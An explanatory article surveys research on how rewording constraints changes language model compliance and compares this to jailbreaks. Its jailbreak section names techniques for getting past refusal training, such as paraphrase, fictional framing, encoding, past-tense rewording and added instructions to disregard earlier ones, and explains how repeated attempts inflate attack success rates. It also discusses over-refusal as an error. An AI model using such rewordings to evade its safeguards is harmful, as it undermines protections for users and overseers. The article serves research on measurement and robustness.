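# How rewording a constraint changes what language models do, and what this has to do with jailbreaks

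## What counts as a constraint, a rewording and a jailbreak

A constraint is an instruction that limits what a language model's reply may look like, such as its length, its format or the subjects it should avoid. "Answer using exactly eight words" is a constraint, and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" is a clumsier rewording of it. Only an eight-word reply satisfies either instruction, so a person would aim for eight words in both cases. Language models are less consistent. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both wordings on eleven models with targets of five to twelve words. The models hit the target in 49.5% of replies under the first wording and 28.9% under the second.

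Rewording can also get a model to answer a harmful request that it would otherwise decline. Both failures may have the same cause, which is that models respond to wording more than to meaning. Whether that is right depends on what "the same constraint" and "the same request" mean, and the two phrases need different tests.

Models learn to follow instructions in stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word of text from the internet. Many models then go through a second, much shorter stage called instruction tuning. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this stage as intended to bring the model's behaviour into line with human preferences. Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until refusals become likely where developers want them, rather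 than giving the model a list of rules to look up.

A constraint is a requirement on a model's behaviour, and it can be written or trained. A written constraint appears in the user's prompt, a file the model reads, or the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. A trained constraint comes from training and does not appear in the prompt. The usual example is refusing to help with weapons. Anyone who can edit the prompt can reword a written constraint, but users cannot reword a trained one, even if the developers began from a written policy.

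Wording sensitivity is a change in behaviour that occurs when the wording changes but the constraint or request stays the same. Its opposite is invariance. Zhan and colleagues measure the sensitivity of a model, or of a group of models, by the wording gap, which is compliance under the best wording in a set minus compliance under the worst. The gap depends on the set as well as the model, because adding a wording can widen it but never narrow it.

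### Three tests of sameness

Under the strictest practical test, two wordings of a constraint are equivalent if every possible reply either satisfies both or breaks both, that is, if S(w₁) = S(w₂), where S(w) is the set of all replies that satisfy a wording w. Zhan and colleagues apply this test with a checker, a small program that splits the whole reply at its spaces and counts the pieces. They hold the task, the target number, the checker and the model's settings constant and vary only the sentence that states the limit. The checker counts a hyphenated word once and also counts a stray formatting symbol with a space on either side, but it does this for every wording, so these quirks cannot explain a difference between two of them.

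As a second test, Zhan and colleagues showed five annotators six unlabeled wordings of the limit at four target lengths and asked whether each instruction required exactly that number of words. All twenty judgments of "Answer using exactly N words" were yes. The "avoid" wording got eighteen, with two annotators each dissenting once. Another exclusion, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", also got all twenty, yet models obeyed it less often than the plain version. The panel was small, and it did not rate the most ordinary prohibition in the study, "Do not use more or fewer than N words", so the claim that this sentence sets the same limit depends on the checker and the reader's own judgment.

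The third test is logical equivalence. Two sentences are equivalent if it is impossible to satisfy either one without satisfying the other. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" is equivalent to "Answer using exactly eight words" because its two negatives cancel.

These tests usually agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they sometimes give different answers. Many people would treat "under 100 words" and "no more than 100 words" as the same request, but a reply of exactly 100 words satisfies only the second. Conversely, "If a reply contains a figure, it must name a source" and "If a reply names no source, it must contain no figure" permit exactly the same replies, but a reader may need a moment to see it. Even the opening pair may differ when the reply is empty. Someone who says nothing has arguably avoided using a wrong number of words, but has not answered in eight. The checker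 counts an empty reply as zero words, which fails under both wordings. The experimenters chose that rule, and it does not follow from the grammar of "avoid".

"Recommended" and "required" are a harder case. "Metric units are required" and "Metric units are recommended" mean different things, but a checker that looks for metric units applies the same test to replies to both. A reply in feet and inches breaks the requirement but only departs from the recommendation, perhaps for a good reason, such as a reader who asked for feet. A model that uses metric units less often under "recommended" is following the word correctly. The output test is therefore reliable only if both sentences call for the set of replies that the checker accepts, and for words of degree, such as "prefer", "try to" or "ideally", people have to judge whether they do. Some readers may also take "avoid" as a slightly milder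 demand than "exactly". The two dissenting votes would fit that reading, though two votes are too few to establish it.

Adding "not" to a constraint changes its polarity, which is whether the sentence affirms or negates. "You should cite a source" and "You should not cite a source" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are when citing a source is optional. The logical denial, or contradictory, of "You should cite a source" is "It is not the case that you should cite a source", which removes the duty without forbidding anything. A reply without a source breaks the first rule and obeys the second, but once the duty is removed, replies with and without a source are equally acceptable. An experimenter who mistakes the denial for a prohibition will therefore wrongly mark replies that cite a source as errors.

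Elkins and Chun (2026) faced this problem in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, where they asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about moral dilemmas, some of the form "They should" do something and some of the form "They should not". A consistent respondent who agrees that they should act must disagree that they should not. But a respondent can consistently disagree with both proposals, because an action can be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun argue that this made no difference in practice, because human coders classed only 1 of 198 sampled replies as "permissible, not required". However, the models had to choose between agreeing and disagreeing before they gave any reasons, which left little room for this middle position, so the question format may partly explain why it was rare.

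Rewording a constraint from positive to negative, or the reverse, can also preserve its meaning if something else in the sentence changes too. For example, "Keep the reply under 100 words" and "Do not let the reply reach 100 words" set the same limit. Comparing how well a model follows each wording can show whether negation itself makes a rule harder to follow. Adding or removing only a "not" produces a different rule, which tests whether the model noticed the change.

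### Two opposite errors

A model can make a mistake by responding to a difference in wording that does not matter, such as when it counts correctly under one wording of a limit but miscounts under an equivalent one. It can also ignore a difference that does matter. For example, in Elkins and Chun's study, the small open-weight models agreed with about 24% of proposals that someone should do something and about 23% of proposals that they should not, much as if the "not" were missing.

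A model can pass a test for only one of the two errors by making the other. A model that gives the same reply to everything is perfectly invariant. One that refuses everything will pass any test that counts only harmful answers, but it will also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one is called over-refusal. A word such as "kill", whose openly negative sense makes a refusal more likely, is called a triggering cue. A sound experiment needs some pairs of prompts whose difference should change the model's behaviour and some whose difference should not.

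Researchers found both errors in models older than today's. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models two passages and asked them to decide whether the first implied the second. One model, T0++, was right 78% of the time when the instruction suited the task. It did just as well when the prompt asked instead whether the text was grammatical, although taking that question literally would have given it a score of 52.7%. Yet two other models in the same study learned the task much more slowly when the answers were "agree" and "disagree" instead of "yes" and "no". McCoy and colleagues expected this sort of sensitivity from programs that train on language and never directly on ideas, and they found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were in digits and 17% when they were in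 words with alternating capitals. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitals, separators and spacing, and used a formal grammar to decide which layouts counted as the same. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, changed by as much as 76 points. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the true gaps were probably larger because the study sampled only ten layouts per task. Newer systems have replaced all these models, so the figures are no guide to the present size of the problem.

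### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards and obtain what the system would normally refuse. The relevant safeguard here is refusal training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the definition in symbols. An attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse, applies some transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply M(T(P)) fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the reply with P and never sees T(P), which may look so different that it no longer reveals what the attacker wanted.

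On this definition a jailbreak looks much like a case of wording sensitivity. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes it that way, as a "failure of invariance" in which the harmful intent stays the same but a change in the prompt's surface form moves the model away from refusal. This description fits some jailbreaks better than others. T may paraphrase the request, but it may also wrap it in a fictional scene, encode it, or add an instruction to disregard earlier ones, and an added instruction is new content. Only jailbreaks that reword the same request are directly comparable to reworded constraints.

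Whether a model "would normally refuse" a request has to be tested, because models do not always refuse the plain version. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight systems the same 264 requests, first plain and then in transformed versions. The systems gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the transformed ones. Only the difference, about 7.6 percentage points, can count as an effect of the transformations, and treating the whole 18.65% as the effect would more than double it. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to the transformed requests. Maple and colleagues leave open whether these systems were robust, failed to make sense of the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts' surface form resembled a jailbreak, whatever they contained.

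The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives each of n requests a score of 1 if a judge J rates any of up to K replies as harmful, and 0 otherwise, then divides the total by n. The experimenter chooses both J and K, and either choice can change the result substantially.

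The success rate rises with the number of attempts, K, even if the attack becomes no more effective. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore has a success rate of 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety. The success rate also depends on the judge, J. A crude judge counts any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases as a success. One family of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases by that standard, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. When Nguyen and colleagues looked at the replies of one of their three models, they found that 31 of 50 had returned the request without answering it.

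In another experiment, they sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to an older model, Llama 2-7B, 100 times each at an ordinary setting of randomness. None of the plain requests had succeeded with this model in their main test. When one success in 100 replies was enough, the success rate was 100% by the list of refusal phrases and 50% by the stricter judge, although some of those replies were incoherent or off the subject. A researcher who tries many paraphrases of a request and counts any success is therefore measuring the effect of repetition as well as wording, and can separate the two only by sending the plain request just as many times.

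### Rewording a rule and rewording a request

A recipe assistant's system prompt might contain the rule "Answer only questions about cooking". An experimenter could replace the rule with "Decline every question that is not about cooking" and, under each version, ask what the weather will be tomorrow. She could also keep the rule and change the question from "What will the weather be tomorrow?" to "I want to grill outside tomorrow, so will it rain?" The assistant might break the rule in either experiment. In the first, it has to interpret both wordings as the same rule, while in the second it has to recognise that the rule applies to the reworded question.

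Studies of written constraints mostly reword the constraint and leave the request alone. Zhan and colleagues, for example, kept the question and varied the sentence that set the word limit. In a jailbreak by rewording, the attacker instead rewords a request that falls under a constraint trained into the model, and the constraint stays fixed.

Two wordings of a rule are the same if the same replies satisfy both, which a checker can often decide. Two wordings of a request are the same if an answer to one would serve as an answer to the other, which is why the judge in *SoK*'s definition refers to the original prompt. A word counter can't check this. Rewording a request can also change what it asks. The question about grilling is arguably a question about cooking, and if it is, the assistant that answers it has kept the rule. Similarly, a request put in the past tense can pass for a question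 about history. To show that a model is inconsistent when it refuses one version and answers the other, one has to show that the rule covers both.

Broken constraints and jailbreaks may also have different causes. A model can break a word limit because it misread the limit or because it counts badly, and since compliance was 49.5% under the favourable wording, bad counting must explain many of the failures. Webson and Pavlick similarly worried that low accuracy in their own results could reflect a lack of competence at the task as well as a failure to understand the instruction. Refusing a request takes almost no skill, so when a model answers a reworded request that it would have refused in plain form, it more likely failed to recognise the request, or something in the new version outweighed its tendency to refuse.

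Studies of rewording vary a rule written in the prompt, while studies of jailbreaks vary the request and test a rule the model learned in training. Because of these two differences, similar failure rates would not establish a common cause. A written rule like the recipe assistant's would allow a better comparison, since researchers could run both experiments on the same model with the same rule. A trained rule has no sentence in the prompt to reword, so they could vary only the request.

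## Rewording constraints that a program can check

Word limits and other constraints that a program can check help researchers tell whether a model misread an instruction or lacks the skill to follow it. Writing a sentence of exactly eight words takes the same skill however the prompt states the limit. If only the wording changes, any difference in compliance that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. A program also applies the same standard to thousands of replies, which a panel of human judges would struggle to do.

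Zhan and colleagues designed their study of word limits in this way and named the method WISE, for Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation. They wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, and divided them evenly among limits of 5, 8, 10 and 12 words. Each model answered every request three times under every wording, for 300 replies per model and wording. The thirteen models came from seven companies and included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Replies from two Gemini models averaged only two to four words whatever the limit, possibly because the software that saved them lost part of the text, so the main results cover the other eleven models.

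### Measuring the effect of wording

Compliance with a wording f is the share of replies that pass the checker. With M models, I tasks and J replies to each task, it is

C(f) = (1 / MIJ) Σ c(m, i, j, f),

where c is 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails, and the sum runs over all models, tasks and replies. Three numbers then summarise a set F of equivalent wordings:

- mean compliance = (1 / |F|) Σ C(f), the average over the wordings in F
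- worst-form compliance = min C(f), the lowest value in F
- wording gap = max C(f) − min C(f), the highest value minus the lowest

For the six wordings in the first experiment, mean compliance was 42.5%, worst-form compliance was 28.9% and the wording gap was 21.2 points. A conventional benchmark states each constraint in one fixed way, so it would have reported only the 49.5% for "Answer using exactly N words".

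Scoring models over several wordings predates this study. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) argued that results from a single instruction template are brittle and proposed measures that combine results over a set of paraphrases. It also argued that different uses call for different measures. For example, a company that writes one prompt and can test it will care about the score on the best wording, while the operator of a public chatbot, whose users phrase things as they like, will care more about the mean score.

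Chance alone produces a gap between a single model's highest and lowest measured rates, even if the true rates are identical. With six wordings, 300 independent replies to each and a true rate of 80%, the expected gap is about six points. Claude Opus 4.8's gap of 4.0 points in the first experiment is therefore not evidence that it is sensitive to wording. It isn't evidence of general robustness either. When Zhan and colleagues tried a different set of wordings, the same model's rate fell from 80.7% under the plain sentence to 24.0% under "Use no word count except N".

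### Exact word counts

The study has three runs of the word-count experiment, each with the plain sentence as its baseline. The first two runs cover eleven models. The third covers the nine whose settings could be matched to the earlier runs.

| Wording | Run | Compliance | Points above or below the plain sentence in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 1 / 2 / 3 | 49.5% / 49.2% / 54.9% | – |
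| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 1 | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 1 | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 1 | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 1 | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 1 | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 2 | 36.9% | −12.2 |
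| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 2 | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 2 | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | 2 | 18.7% | −30.5 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 3 | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 3 | 36.7% | −18.2 |

Chance does not explain the larger differences. When the plain sentence was measured again in the second run, it scored almost the same as in the first. Zhan and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the companies, models and tasks, which gave a 95% interval of 12.9 to 29.0 points for the 20.5-point drop. The differences for "Do not fail to" and for "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" were too small to distinguish from zero. Results for single models vary more between runs. DeepSeek Chat scored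 36.3%, 34.0% and 49.3% with the same plain sentence, perhaps because its provider changed the model behind that name, so only comparisons within a run are safe.

Negation cannot fully explain the differences in compliance, because the sentence with two negatives did as well as the plain one, and two sentences that both start with "Avoid" differed by 18 points. The third run tested this with two affirmative sentences, one that differed from the plain instruction only in being longer and one that put the number at the end. Compliance fell under both, and the sentence with the number at the end did nearly as badly as "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which scored 33.8% in that run. An experimenter who compared only the plain sentence with the "avoid" sentence might therefore blame negation for a drop that an affirmative sentence also produces.

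Four of the twelve wordings in the table contain the phrase "exactly N words", and these four have the highest compliance relative to their baselines, never more than 6.7 points below. The other eight all fall at least 8.6 points below, including the affirmative sentence with the number at the end, which contains "exactly N" but not the full phrase. Models may therefore respond mainly to a familiar phrase and pay less attention to the grammar around it. Zhan and colleagues did not set out to test this pattern, so this interpretation is after the fact. Testing it would require an experiment that varied the phrase, the sentence length, the position of the number and the negation separately, because the present wordings change several of these at once.

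When told "Avoid using any number of words other than N", models often seem to have answered as if they had no word limit. Their replies missed the target by 2.96 words on average, compared with 0.71 for the plain sentence. Asked for five words on the capital of France, GPT-4o mini gave the six-word answer "The capital of France is Paris", which is what one would expect without a limit. With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of replies were only one or two words long, compared with 0.5% for the plain sentence. DeepSeek Chat, for instance, answered "Jupiter" where it had earlier written a correct five-word sentence.

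People mostly understood the sentences that models had trouble following. The five annotators unanimously accepted "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as an exact limit, yet it lowered compliance by 12.2 points. They accepted "Use no word count except N" in 18 of 20 cases, and it lowered compliance by 30.5 points. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, partly because nearly every answer was yes. They did not rate the two affirmative control sentences, but those are hard to read any other way.

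Rewording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain sentence. Under "Use no word count except N", it fell to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the 54 untied pairs of models, 13 (24.1%) changed order. The second run's least disruptive wording still reversed 7.4% of pairs. A leaderboard that uses one template therefore partly measures how well each model handles that template.

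The instructions were in English and the target replies were five to twelve words long, so these results are little evidence of how models handle a limit on a 2,000-word essay. GPT-5.5's drop from 62.7% to 43.0% under the "avoid" sentence was also measured with its reasoning turned off. Reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it could draft a sentence, count it and correct it. The drop might then shrink because the model recovers from a poor first reading of the instruction, or persist because it counts carefully towards the wrong goal.

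### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues next replaced the word limit with a rule about vocabulary. Each reply had to contain a given keyword exactly once, and the keyword did not appear in the request. The six models in the main comparison complied 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. The wording gap of 33.2 points is the largest in the study.

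Most of the failures were omissions. Across seven models, the share of replies without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive instruction to 47.5% under the prohibition and 58.9% under "avoid". The share that used it more than once fell from 7.5% to 2.5%, so omissions account for the whole loss of compliance.

One explanation is that models read a rule about using a word once as a ban on the word. An "avoid" version might read "Avoid using the word 'river' any number of times other than once", and the first five words alone would be a ban. The keyword instructions are in the paper's released data but not in the paper itself. The annotators rated only the word-count sentences, so it is unknown whether people would also read the keyword sentence as a ban. If many people did, the result would reflect the unclear sentence more than the models.

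Another, simpler explanation is that the models ignored the instruction. They would usually have omitted the keyword anyway, because the answers were short and the request did not mention it. The study had no condition without a keyword rule. An experimenter could add one and choose keywords that often appear in ordinary answers. A model that used the word less often under "avoid" than with no rule must then have read the instruction as a ban, while one that used it equally often probably ignored the rule.

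The results for individual models are evidence against any explanation that applies to "avoid" in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7% when "avoid" stated a word limit, but only from 78.7% to 77.7% when it stated the keyword rule. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern, dropping modestly on word limits but falling from 91.7% to 38.3% on keywords. Claude Haiku therefore does not disregard everything that follows "avoid", and the explanation for the keyword failures probably has to involve the particular sentence and what each model tends to do with it. Instructions that start with "do not" or "avoid" sometimes produce the forbidden behaviour, but why they do is a separate problem that concerns negation more than counting.

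The effect was smaller when the limit was looser. When any reply of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the six models complied with the positive instruction in 89.4% of cases, the prohibition in 85.8% and "avoid" in 80.6%. The 3.6-point difference between the first two could be due to chance. A wider range includes near misses and many sentences that a model would write if it ignored the limit, so the smaller gap does not show that models understood these instructions better.

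The last test required a reply in valid JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields, with the right fields and nothing else. Compliance was 20.6% with "avoid", 16.1% with the prohibition and 13.1% with the positive instruction. Zhan and colleagues conclude that "avoid" does not always reduce compliance, but its lead here depends on one of the six models. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% with the positive instruction to 55.0% with "avoid", while DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3% and two Claude models scored zero under every wording. Without GPT-4o mini, average compliance would be 14.3% for the positive instruction and 13.7% for "avoid", so the result does not show that models in general follow JSON instructions better when they start with "avoid". GPT-4o mini did much worse with "avoid" on both word limits and keywords, which shows that one model can respond to the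 same wording in opposite ways on different tasks.

### Rephrasing ordinary instructions

The sentences in the word-count experiment are a little artificial, since few people would write "Use no word count except eight". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from more ordinary prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. These came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that code can check, such as a minimum length or a required format. The best models pass nearly all of the prompts, and GPT-5 scored 95.9%.

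For each prompt they had a language model write nine "cousin prompts", in three groups of three:

- Rephrasings keep the task and the constraint. "Write a blog post … with at least 400 words" becomes a request for a blog-style article that "should be at least 400 words long".
- Prompts with a distractor keep the original constraint and add another that is compatible with it, such as a blank line between paragraphs.
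- Reconfigured prompts change the constraint or the task, for example from at least 400 words to around 450.

Only the rephrasings test sensitivity to wording alone. An added constraint gives the model more to do, and "around 450 words" is a different and harder target than "at least 400". Dong and colleagues treat all three groups in their extended benchmark, IFEval++, as tests of reliability, which is reasonable for a user who wants a dependable assistant. But the combined score does not measure how models respond to equivalent wordings.

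Their measure, reliable@k, gives a group of k related prompts a score of 1 if the model passes every one and 0 if it fails any:

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise,

where passed(y) is 1 for a reply that meets all its constraints. The benchmark score is the average over the 541 groups. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. The score for an original prompt and its three rephrasings is reliable@4, and the score for the original and all nine cousins is reliable@10.

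The relative drop from accuracy to reliable@10 was 18.3% for GPT-5 and up to 61.8% among the 46 models. Much of such a drop can occur even if wording has no effect. A model that fails randomly and independently 4.1% of the time, whatever the wording, will pass one prompt with probability 0.959 and all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. GPT-5 passed all ten in 78.4% of groups, which is more often than this hypothetical model would.

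| Model | Original prompt | Original and 3 rephrasings | Same, if failures were independent | All ten prompts | Same, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 14.4% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 11.3% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

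The prediction that assumes independent failures is only a reference point. Some tasks are harder than others, so a model that fails one version of a task is likely to fail the next version too. Clustered failures affect fewer groups than the same number of scattered failures. At the extreme, a model that always failed the same 4.1% of tasks would have no drop. The observed scores lie between this extreme and the independent prediction, as they would for a model with some hard tasks, some random failures and some sensitivity to wording. The drop alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

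GPT-5 passed the original prompt in 95.9% of groups, and passed both the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4%. So in 5.5% of groups, or about 30 prompts, it passed the original but failed at least one rephrasing. LLaMA-3.3-70B lost 3.2 points in the same comparison. Adding distractors instead lowered GPT-5's score to 86.5%, and changing the constraint or task lowered it to 88.7%, so rewording alone had the smallest effect of the three.

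Sending the original prompt four times as a control would help to show how much of the 5.5-point loss comes from rewording and how much from repetition. If GPT-5 passed all four runs in 92% of groups, repetition could account for 3.9 points, leaving only about 1.6 for wording. If it passed all four in 95.5%, nearly the whole loss would be due to the rephrasings. Dong and colleagues describe such a measure, in which the same prompt runs k times, as complementary to theirs.

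Such a control would change little for many of their models, because they used greedy decoding by default. With greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable next word, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. If the reply to the original passes and the reply to a rephrasing fails, the rewording must then have caused the difference. But GPT-5 may be an exception. *When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) avoided using GPT-5 because users cannot set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

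Even with no randomness, a rephrasing may fail for reasons that have little to do with the phrase itself. A reply that barely reaches 400 words can fall short after any change to the prompt, including one that makes the request clearer. This is erratic sensitivity, in which each rewording changes the result unpredictably. The effect in the word-count experiment was more systematic, since "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered compliance on average across 100 tasks and eleven models. Both are failures of invariance, but only systematic sensitivity lets someone predict which wording will fail.

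Dong and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which small changes to the limit itself had large effects. They gave Qwen3-8B versions of 48 prompts with limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the replies fail, although the second limit should be easier to meet, since any reply that satisfies the first also satisfies it. The two constraints aren't equivalent, so this isn't wording sensitivity as defined for the word-count experiment, but it is a similar kind of instability.

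The quality of the rephrasings matters more for reliable@k than for an average, since one faulty prompt spoils a whole group. If 1% of cousin prompts were faulty, about 9% of groups would contain at least one, because each group has nine. Dong and colleagues therefore had a second language model inspect every prompt alongside the code that would check the reply. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which they had deliberately planted errors. They also point out that GPT-5 could not have passed 78.4% of the groups if faulty prompts were common. However, up to 21.6% of groups could still be faulty, so faults may account for some of GPT-5's few failures on the rephrasings.

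### Whether the scoring creates the effect

Some apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers score replies. Zhan and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025) for the finding that an evaluation can exaggerate prompt sensitivity when its scoring fails to recognise valid answers. For example, if a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and "The capital is Canberra" to another, a scorer that accepts only "Canberra" will record a failure, although both answers are correct. Much of the early evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from tests of knowledge and classification, where this can happen.

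The objection is weaker when the constraint is about the text itself, because a six-word reply breaks a five-word limit whatever form it takes. The word count could still be misleading if one wording made models add headings or opening phrases, since the checker counts those too. But openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4% of replies under every wording in the second word-count run, so they cannot explain drops of 12 to 30 points. The objection doesn't explain the missing keywords either, because a program can find a whole word in a sentence without interpreting the sentence.

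GPT-4o mini's rise from 7.0% to 55.0% on the JSON test might largely disappear with a more lenient checker. The main failure was a reply that the strict checker could not read, and the published examples include correct data inside Markdown code-block markers, which many programs could remove automatically. However, the instruction demanded JSON and nothing else, so the markers do break the rule. How serious this is depends on the program that has to read the reply. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understood the data format should report results from both a strict checker and a lenient one.

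### Rewording whole problems

Exact-count and keyword rules are short, and a program can check whether the output follows them. More often, people give a model a longer description from which it has to work out the constraints. Pellegrino and Mauro studied this in constraint programming, where a user writes the rules of a puzzle or schedule in a formal language and a solver searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate eleven well-known problems, including Sudoku, from English into such a language.

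They gave each problem in its original form, then in a new setting, and finally in the new setting with an added distraction. Sudoku became a puzzle about placing queens in different garments on a nine-by-nine chessboard. The number of problems that each model represented correctly fell with each step:

| Model | Original | New setting | New setting and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
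| GPT-4 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

All three models still recognised the structure of Sudoku in the chess version. They failed when the description also asked them to "maximise" the number of garments on the board, because they wrote a program that looked for the best arrangement instead of one that met the rules. Pellegrino and Mauro attribute this failure to the word "maximise" alone. In another problem, changing only the setting, from a schedule for building cars with various options to a plan for assembling knapsacks with accessories, led all three models to replace the separate demand for each type with one total.

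Memorization may explain part of the decline, because the original problems are standard examples that probably appeared in the models' training data. Given the first half of each description, Claude 4 closely matched the original second half for five of the eleven problems, GPT-4 for four and DeepSeek-R1 for six. A model that has memorized a published solution needs the familiar wording to retrieve it. When the description included an explicit formula, the models usually followed it and ignored the distraction, which suggests that precise notation can help models keep to a constraint when the story around it changes.

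This is weaker evidence about wording than the word-count study. Pellegrino and Mauro judged the programs by hand, gave each model one attempt and tested only eleven problems. They also changed more than the words. The new version of one problem left out some calculations from the original, and several distractions could reasonably be taken for new goals. If a customer says that she wants to maximise the number of accessories, a programmer might well write a program that does so. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that all their versions are equivalent. Their results suggest that models depend on familiar settings and on words such as "maximise", but don't provide a clean estimate of how much each matters.

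### Training on one wording

Developers can use a checker in training as well as testing. The model writes several replies, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If every training prompt states the constraint the same way, the model might learn to follow it only when it is worded that way.

Liu and Tang (2026) provide a partial test in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write tunes in a text notation under constraints such as key, length and largest interval between notes. They used a fixed template for each constraint, so a request for D major always read "the tune must be in D major". Training raised the share of tunes that met all the constraints from 16% to about 80% on a mixed set of prompts in the same template. They then wrote 60 requests in free wording, as an ordinary user would. The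 untrained model met all the constraints in 4 of these, and the trained model in 35.

The skill therefore carried over to other wordings, but the model did not necessarily become less sensitive to wording, because compliance can rise under every wording while the gap between them grows. For example, if compliance rose from 10% to 80% under the training template and from 8% to 60% under other phrasings, the gap would grow from 2 points to 20. The free-form requests are also different tasks from the template prompts, so the difference between 35 out of 60 and 80% reflects both the wording and the difficulty of the tunes.

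Dong and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B on new cousin prompts derived from IFEval, with replies by LLaMA-3.3-70B that had passed the checks. Reliability on IFEval++ rose steadily and exceeded 45% after 200 training steps, while training on a general collection of instructions slightly reduced it. The training prompts came from the same 541 originals as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the model may have learned these particular tasks as well as a general tolerance for rewording. Testing for such tolerance with ten versions of every prompt also requires ten times as many replies. Dong and colleagues got larger gains without training by generating several replies and keeping one that the checker accepted, but this works only where a checker exists.

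## Negation and prohibitions

A model told not to write "Paris" may write it anyway for either of two reasons. It may fail to process the "not", so that the instruction works mainly as a mention of Paris. Or it may process the "not" but still fail to suppress a word that its training has made very likely. In the first case, the word should be at least as likely with the instruction as without it. In the second, the instruction should make the word less likely, and failures should cluster where the word is the natural thing to write. Word limits stated with "avoid" can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't forbid a particular word whose probability researchers could measure.

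### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how probable a word was with and without an instruction forbidding it. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and inspect the numbers inside it. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France or the last word of an idiom. Rana accepted a prompt only if a second language model, which did not see the intended answer, gave the same word.

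Each prompt had two versions. One asked a question and required a one-word answer. The other added "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", with the relevant word in place of "Paris". Rana calls the probability of the word in the version without the prohibition its semantic pressure, P₀:

P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(end | v),

where the sum runs over spellings v of the word, such as "paris", "Paris" and "PARIS", P(v) is the probability that the answer starts with that spelling, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word stops there. The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

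The model then answered each prompt 16 times with the prohibition in place, which gave 40,000 answers. Rana fitted a curve to the share of answers that contained the forbidden word:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

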